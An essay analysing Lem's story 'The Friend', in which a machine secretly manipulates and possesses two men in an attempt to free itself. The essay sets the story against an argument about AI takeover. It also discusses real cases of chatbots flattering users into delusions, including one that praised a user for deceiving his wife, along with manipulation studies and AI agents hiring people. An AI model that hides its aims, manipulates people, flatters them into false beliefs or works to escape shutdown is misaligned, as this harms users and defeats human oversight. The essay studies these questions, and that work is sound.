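The evening before, a Monday, the narrator had left Harden with the upturned conjugator, gone into the next room and taken the sticks of Wood's metal from the drawer. This alloy of bismuth, lead, tin and cadmium melts at about 70 °C, more than 100 degrees below ordinary tin-lead solder. He says he hardly knew why he picked it up, but then he remembered Harden's bare room and stopped hesitating.

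He expected the joints to fail and the friend to send the apparatus back for repair, perhaps even to come in person. He enjoyed the thought of tricking someone he regarded as a selfish extortionist. He did not know that the friend was a machine or that he might be defending humanity.

The day before, at tea, the narrator had resolved to open Harden's eyes to this so-called friendship when the right moment came. He never managed that conversation and used the solder instead. Asymptote argues that the pathos of failing to communicate with another person often drives the action in this collection, and that seems right here. The machine gave the narrator his reason for the sabotage by exploiting Harden so badly.

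The machine learns of the trick only by reading the narrator's mind, because Harden, who was also in the workshop, could not tell one silvery metal from another. Even then it is slow to notice. It expects two human minds to add no more than a spoonful of water to a sea, so it leaves the reading to a subordinate part of itself. It is thinking about people's resistance to perfection and drafting its proclamations when it receives an alarm from the edge of its awareness that the narrator has betrayed it and the conjugator will soon fail.

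The machine uses the narrator's body to make the repair. Finding no tools nearby, it bites off pieces of wire with his teeth and wraps them around live conductors with his bare hands. His arms jerk with the shocks, which the machine feels only dully. Then it sees a drop of silver metal run from a hot joint. It thinks millions of times faster than the body can move, but it cannot make his fingers go faster.

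In its fear, the machine kills Harden, whom it calls the first traitor, presumably because he lied about the narrator. This leaves it with only one of its two human helpers when it needs them most. It spares the narrator because he is still working, although it knows that if the link breaks, he will come back with a crowd that will tear it apart. It can barely feel him now. It wants to kill him too, but the connection fails.

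The narrator comes to on the concrete, bleeding from the mouth and feeling unbearably small. The conjugator is cold and dark. The voice above him howls, begging for mercy and promising rewards faster than a human could speak. He stumbles over Harden, who is lying on his back, eyes wide open, with the black wire still running from beneath his head. He tries artificial respiration, smashes the conjugator and tramples the gelatine, but cannot remember in what order. In his panic he hammers on the iron door without seeing that the key is in the lock. Finally he breaks through the boards of the outer door.

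### Loose ends and the fire

Lem does not explain why the soft joints survived the first time the machine used the conjugator. The wounds on Harden's neck on Tuesday afternoon show that the machine had already joined itself to him, almost certainly on Monday night. One guess is that the first session was too short to melt the joints, since Egger's set ran for about an hour before its joints melted. Another is that the load of a second person heated the joints more.

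The missing tools are also puzzling, because the table was full of them when the narrator first saw the cellar the night before, and the machine has just ordered the two men to build something in an hour. Harden may have moved them, or Lem may have forgotten they were there.

The cause of the fire is also uncertain. From the edge of the square, the narrator sees flames in the windows on every floor and thinks he can still hear the howling. He guesses that the machine started the fire, and he has some reason to, since he has just shared a mind that imagined exploding and was terrified of being torn apart by a crowd. Fire on every floor also suggests a cause that reached the whole building. But he had struck an arc from a high-voltage bar and smashed electrical equipment in the cellar, which could have started the fire by accident.

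## How well the story fits the argument about AI takeover

### What critics have made of it

Polish critics have paid more attention to the machine's bid for power than English-language reviewers have. Jerzy Jarzębski, who wrote the commentaries to Lem's collected works, singled out "The Friend" in Academia's interview *Co widział Stanisław L* (2017) as a story about a computer that wanted to take control of civilisation. He finds it funny that the computer fills a huge building with old-fashioned valves, and supposes that a modern one would fit in a briefcase. That comparison is now out of date, because the largest AI systems run in data centres much bigger than Lem's tower.

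Jarzębski thinks the computer is a pretext and the story is really about a lonely, unsuccessful man who betrays humanity because a machine makes him feel that he rules the world. This reading is harsh on Harden, who mostly wants to be useful.

In *Zwierciadło człowieczeństwa*, a comparison of Lem with the American writer Philip K. Dick, Sobota (2023) calls the story one of literature's first pessimistic visions of strong AI, meaning a machine that is self-aware and makes its own choices. Calling it one of the first is generous, since robots wipe out humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) and protect people so thoroughly that life becomes unbearable in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). Sobota also argues that the machine uses a man as an extra sense organ. It does, but it expects little from human minds and puts the two men to manual work at once.

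English-language reviewers have mostly written about things other than AI takeover. Asymptote's reviewer reads the story as being about friendship frustrated by a connecting machine. Di Filippo associates it with the horror of an uncaring universe. Clegg (2021), in *The Truth and Other Stories (SF)*, found the build-up "tedious in the extreme" and complained that most of the fifty pages consist of a stranger describing an electronic device in a frustratingly roundabout way. The machine recruits its helpers in those pages, so a reader interested in manipulation would probably want to keep them. Clegg also reports that Kim Stanley Robinson admits in his foreword that Lem took little notice of existing science fiction and reused themes already familiar by the 1950s. The passages reviewers quote from Robinson are about Lem's voice, humour and views on the genre, not "The Friend".

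No AI safety author appears to have discussed the story, though a passing mention on a forum would be easy to miss. The comparison with AI takeover therefore has to start from the story itself.

### The argument in four premises

AI takeover means an AI system gaining control over humanity's future against or without human consent. A simple version of the argument that this could happen, in a form close to Lem's plot, runs as follows:

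Premise 1: An AI system is very capable but has no hands.

Premise 2: Someone is willing to act for it.

Premise 3: It hides its aims from its helpers and its owners.

Premise 4: It uses the help to free itself from the people who could switch it off.

Conclusion: Such a system could take control of humanity's future without human consent.

The machine's lack of hands fits the argument almost perfectly. It can design a device that no radio amateur understands, speak through a loudspeaker, and switch the current in the cellar on and off, but it cannot solder a joint and has to send a clerk out to borrow wire.

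The story fits the idea of a willing helper less well, because the machine never has the consent of the person whose skill it most needs. Harden is willing until the machine connects itself to him, after which his consent no longer matters. The narrator does the skilled work, but he does it for Harden and dislikes the friend.

The machine's hidden aims fit the argument well. Harden knows who his friend is but not what the conjugator is for, and the narrator knows neither. Nobody at the firm appears to suspect anything either. Di Filippo remarks that Lem seems to have little faith in organisations and makes all his protagonists loners. That is true of this story, in which no engineer, policeman or official helps to stop the machine.

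The story explicitly shows the machine trying to become independent, but the joints melt when the attempt has barely begun, and its later stages happen only in the machine's simulation. Lem shows an attempt at takeover and leaves open whether it could have worked. The narrator thinks the fate of the world was at stake, but his judgment may be affected by having just shared the mind of a machine that believed itself indestructible.

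### Possession, theology and solder

A sceptic could object that the machine gains its real power by seizing bodies. Harden drags the narrator to the conjugator with a strength that isn't his own, rather than talking him into it. A chatbot has no counterpart to a wire that lets a machine control a man's body, so we may learn little about persuasion from a story that depends on one.

*Summa technologiae* (2019), a Polish reissue of Lem's 1964 book on the future of technology, describes a machine that supplies a person's nerves with every sight, sound and touch, so that he lives in an artificial world. Lem points out that the machine controls all the information that reaches the person from outside but does not directly control what his brain does with it, so he can still analyse it and perhaps detect the fraud. The conjugator goes further, because it reads memories and moves limbs.

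Before the Monday night when the machine probably first connects itself to him, Harden is closer to the person in the artificial world. He still thinks for himself, but the machine controls much of what he knows about the project. The conjugator exists only because he and the narrator bought, built and carried it while they were free to stop, so the possession depends on earlier manipulation. But this reply covers only the first two weeks of the plot. Once the connection fails and the machine can only use words, its pleas and promises do not work on the narrator.

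Another difficulty is that much of the monologue, with its gods, paradise and hell, is closer to theology than to engineering. Lem seems to have cared about this theme for its own sake, since he gave it a whole story in "The Journal" (1962). According to Di Filippo, that story's narrator considers itself omniscient and omnipotent. Asymptote calls the story a thinly veiled diatribe about creation and the limits of omnipotence.

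The takeover argument can still hold, because it does not require the machine to have a sensible purpose. It requires only a purpose that makes growth and an independent power supply useful, and the machine has one for as long as it stays interested in humanity. The theology is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to predict the behaviour of real systems from the story, because engineers do not train AI systems by leaving them isolated and bored.

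A political reading explains the same passages at least as well. *Science fiction a polityka* (Jarzębski 1983), a study of politics in Lem's work, describes two kinds of ruler in his robot fairy tales of the 1960s and 1970s. Kings rule by whim and feel an emptiness that fills with fear and cruelty, and in one tale this emptiness leads a tyrant to destroy himself. Inventors try to build happy societies by simple recipes, but their creations refuse to work as planned. Jarzębski does not connect these rulers with "The Friend", but its machine resembles both. It has an inventor's recipe for a perfect humanity and a king's emptiness, and it may burn down its own tower. Lem's first readers had recently lived under a government that claimed to be perfecting society, so they could recognise this kind of ruler without a theory of AI.

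The soft solder is the hardest of these points to answer. A machine that can simulate a year in a second loses to a boy who used the wrong solder, when a careful planner would have tested the device or had a spare. The machine's secrecy explains this in part, since it left no helper who could inspect the work. But the machine also loses because of the hardware of its time. Asymptote observes that when people could handle a computer's workings with their fingers, they could take apart what they had put together. Lem's machine has one body in one building. A trained AI model's files fit on a few disks and can run in any suitable data centre, so sabotaging one device would not do the same damage. The ending is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop a modern system.

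### Electrocracy

Lem returned to machine rule five years after "The Friend", but he dropped nearly everything that makes the story frightening. In *Summa Technologiae* (translated into English by Joanna Zylinska in 2013), he imagines a country that puts a regulator in charge of its economy. He calls it a black box because nobody, including its designers, knows how it reaches its decisions. It learns from its mistakes and may act differently when the same situation recurs. Lem discusses the result under the heading "The Dangers of Electrocracy".

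Lem's main example is birth control. The regulator predicts that population growth will lower the standard of living. It learns of a harmless chemical that would reduce the days on which a woman can conceive from more than a hundred a year to a few, and it decides to add the chemical to the drinking water. The plan works only if nobody knows about it, because people would otherwise drink from wells and rivers. As safeguards, Lem then requires the regulator to publish its plans and gives a board of human advisers the power to stop them.

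The board stops this plan, but it will not recognise most harmful plans, and if it intervenes too often, the regulator cannot regulate. The regulator keeps looking for something that works. Suppose a medicine against tooth decay causes a mutation that lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation that a cure for baldness causes. The regulator notices that births fall where people take the tooth medicine, and it promotes the medicine. The board's scientists test it on animals, which do not take baldness cures, and find nothing wrong.

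Lem insists that the regulator is not an "electronic Satan". It isn't hiding anything, because it has no information about genes and has found only a correlation. A century later, prosperity might come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general fall in intelligence because clever people are harder to regulate. Lem calls this drift towards secret rule "cryptocracy" and concludes that decisions should always remain in human hands.

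The regulator fits much of today's concern about AI better than the machine in the cellar does. It isn't lonely or ambitious, and nobody has to smuggle parts to it, because people put it in power themselves. In pursuing the goal they gave it, it harms them through side effects that neither they nor it can see. Lem shows that a system can get around human oversight without meaning to deceive anyone, a possibility absent from "The Friend".

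The two works also share an idea, in almost the same words. In the story, the machine's ideal is a perfect humanity that individual spontaneity cannot disturb. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem writes that human societies have practically always used customs and prohibitions to reduce individual spontaneity, because it might upset their equilibrium. He adds that a stable society needs far less restriction. The machine's ideal is less alien than it looks because it takes this old human habit to its limit.

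The story is in one respect more pessimistic than Lem was in 1964, when he recommended using such machines to model society and answer hard questions while people make the decisions. The firm on Wilson Square already works much like this, since its machines calculate and translate, and its customers decide what to do with the results. Even so, one of the machines finds a lonely clerk and starts making its own plans.

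Lem described a different route to machine supremacy in "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), which Lloyd-Jones's collection also includes. A disgraced scientist tells how he built an omniscient mechanical brain. When he switches it on, it explains that evolution could not produce it directly and so had to create human beings first to build it. Di Filippo takes the story to be about humanity dethroning itself. The machine does not need to trick anyone into making it, because building it is the scientist's own life's work. The danger comes from human curiosity and ambition, which seem a likelier source of powerful machines than secret work in a cellar.

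Robots with plans reappear in Lem's tales of Pirx the pilot. In "The Trial" (discussed by Sobota under its Polish title, "Rozprawa"), an android that hopes to rule humanity writes to Pirx that it has little emotional life but that music means a great deal to it. The machine in the cellar, with its Adagio, also liked music. Jarzębski notes that the android in "The Trial" loses because it cannot understand irrational action. Lem had already used a similar ending in "The Friend", whose narrator says he hardly knew why he picked up the solder.

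### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The conjugator is fictional, but there is now some evidence on whether real machines can get people to do things by misleading them or exploiting their needs. In each case, it also matters whether the system had its own aim, as Lem's machine does.

The nearest real counterpart to Harden is a married man from upstate New York who asked reporters to call him James. Gold's 2025 CNN report, *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, describes how he came to believe that ChatGPT was conscious and that he had to free it. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement. The chatbot told him what to buy and where, and coached him through commands he copied into the machine. He told his wife he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. The chatbot praised this as a "disarming" choice and said it "buys us time".

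James also kept the project from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Much of this matches Harden's story, including the money, the secrecy and the belief that a trapped friend depends on him. But James worked in technology and had a family and friends. After nine weeks he had a home computer system he called "very slightly cool", but the chatbot had not escaped.

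He came out of it when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and found a huge security flaw. Brooks had asked it several times whether the discovery was real, and each time it assured him that it was. He gave up the belief after taking the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Both men needed a source outside the conversation, and Harden's oaths of secrecy kept the narrator from consulting one.

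Neither report gives any evidence that ChatGPT wanted the computer. James now thinks that an earlier conversation about AI becoming sentient had set off a kind of role-play. A simpler mechanism, the chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, may be enough to explain what happened. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot biased towards pleasing users by agreeing with them can lead even a perfectly rational user into false certainty. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces the problem but does not remove it. On this account, James supplied the idea of a rescue and the chatbot agreed with it, whereas Lem's machine needed its device and went looking for someone to build it.

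Other people have felt the same pity. One user whose chats were studied for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) believed that the chatbot was being "tormented", and the chatbot persuaded them that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. The Human Line Project, which runs a support group that Brooks helped to found, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals of various kinds. Those cases come from people who sought help or told their stories, so they don't show how common the problem is. Michigan Public reports an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, which would be about 560,000 out of 800 million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis, whether or not ChatGPT caused them.

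Controlled experiments avoid some of these difficulties. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their beliefs about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards everyone rated their beliefs again and chose whether to act on them, including with money.

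The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both chat conditions. They also told it to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other. The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it was able to change what people believed and did. But using them more often did not consistently make it more successful, and results differed between topics and countries.

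These results support the premise that a machine can move people towards a goal they cannot see. They give little evidence about whether it would choose to, because the researchers set the goal. The measure of success counts ordinary persuasion as well as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's messages mattered more than tailoring them to the person. By contrast, the machine gives Harden few facts and relies on his loneliness. A short chat with a paid volunteer may not capture what happened to James over nine weeks.

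A machine without hands can now also hire people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) pay people for jobs such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains every physical ability a human has, including driving cars and moving objects, and so could commit physical crimes through the people it hires.

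In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on one day that month. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some of the jobs were plainly abusive, such as creating fake accounts or impersonating someone. Workers see a description of the task but not its purpose, much as the narrator saw a circuit but not what it was for. An employer on the site can pay strangers, so it doesn't need devotion like Harden's or pity like the narrator's.

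It is unclear whether any of these employers had aims of their own. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site's software connections for fraud, but only hints of agents acting beyond what their owners intended. One account, called Clawdia, connected through the channel for AI agents and advertised an urgent delivery, but the researchers could not rule out that a person was behind it. The workers had even less evidence, since the site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software.
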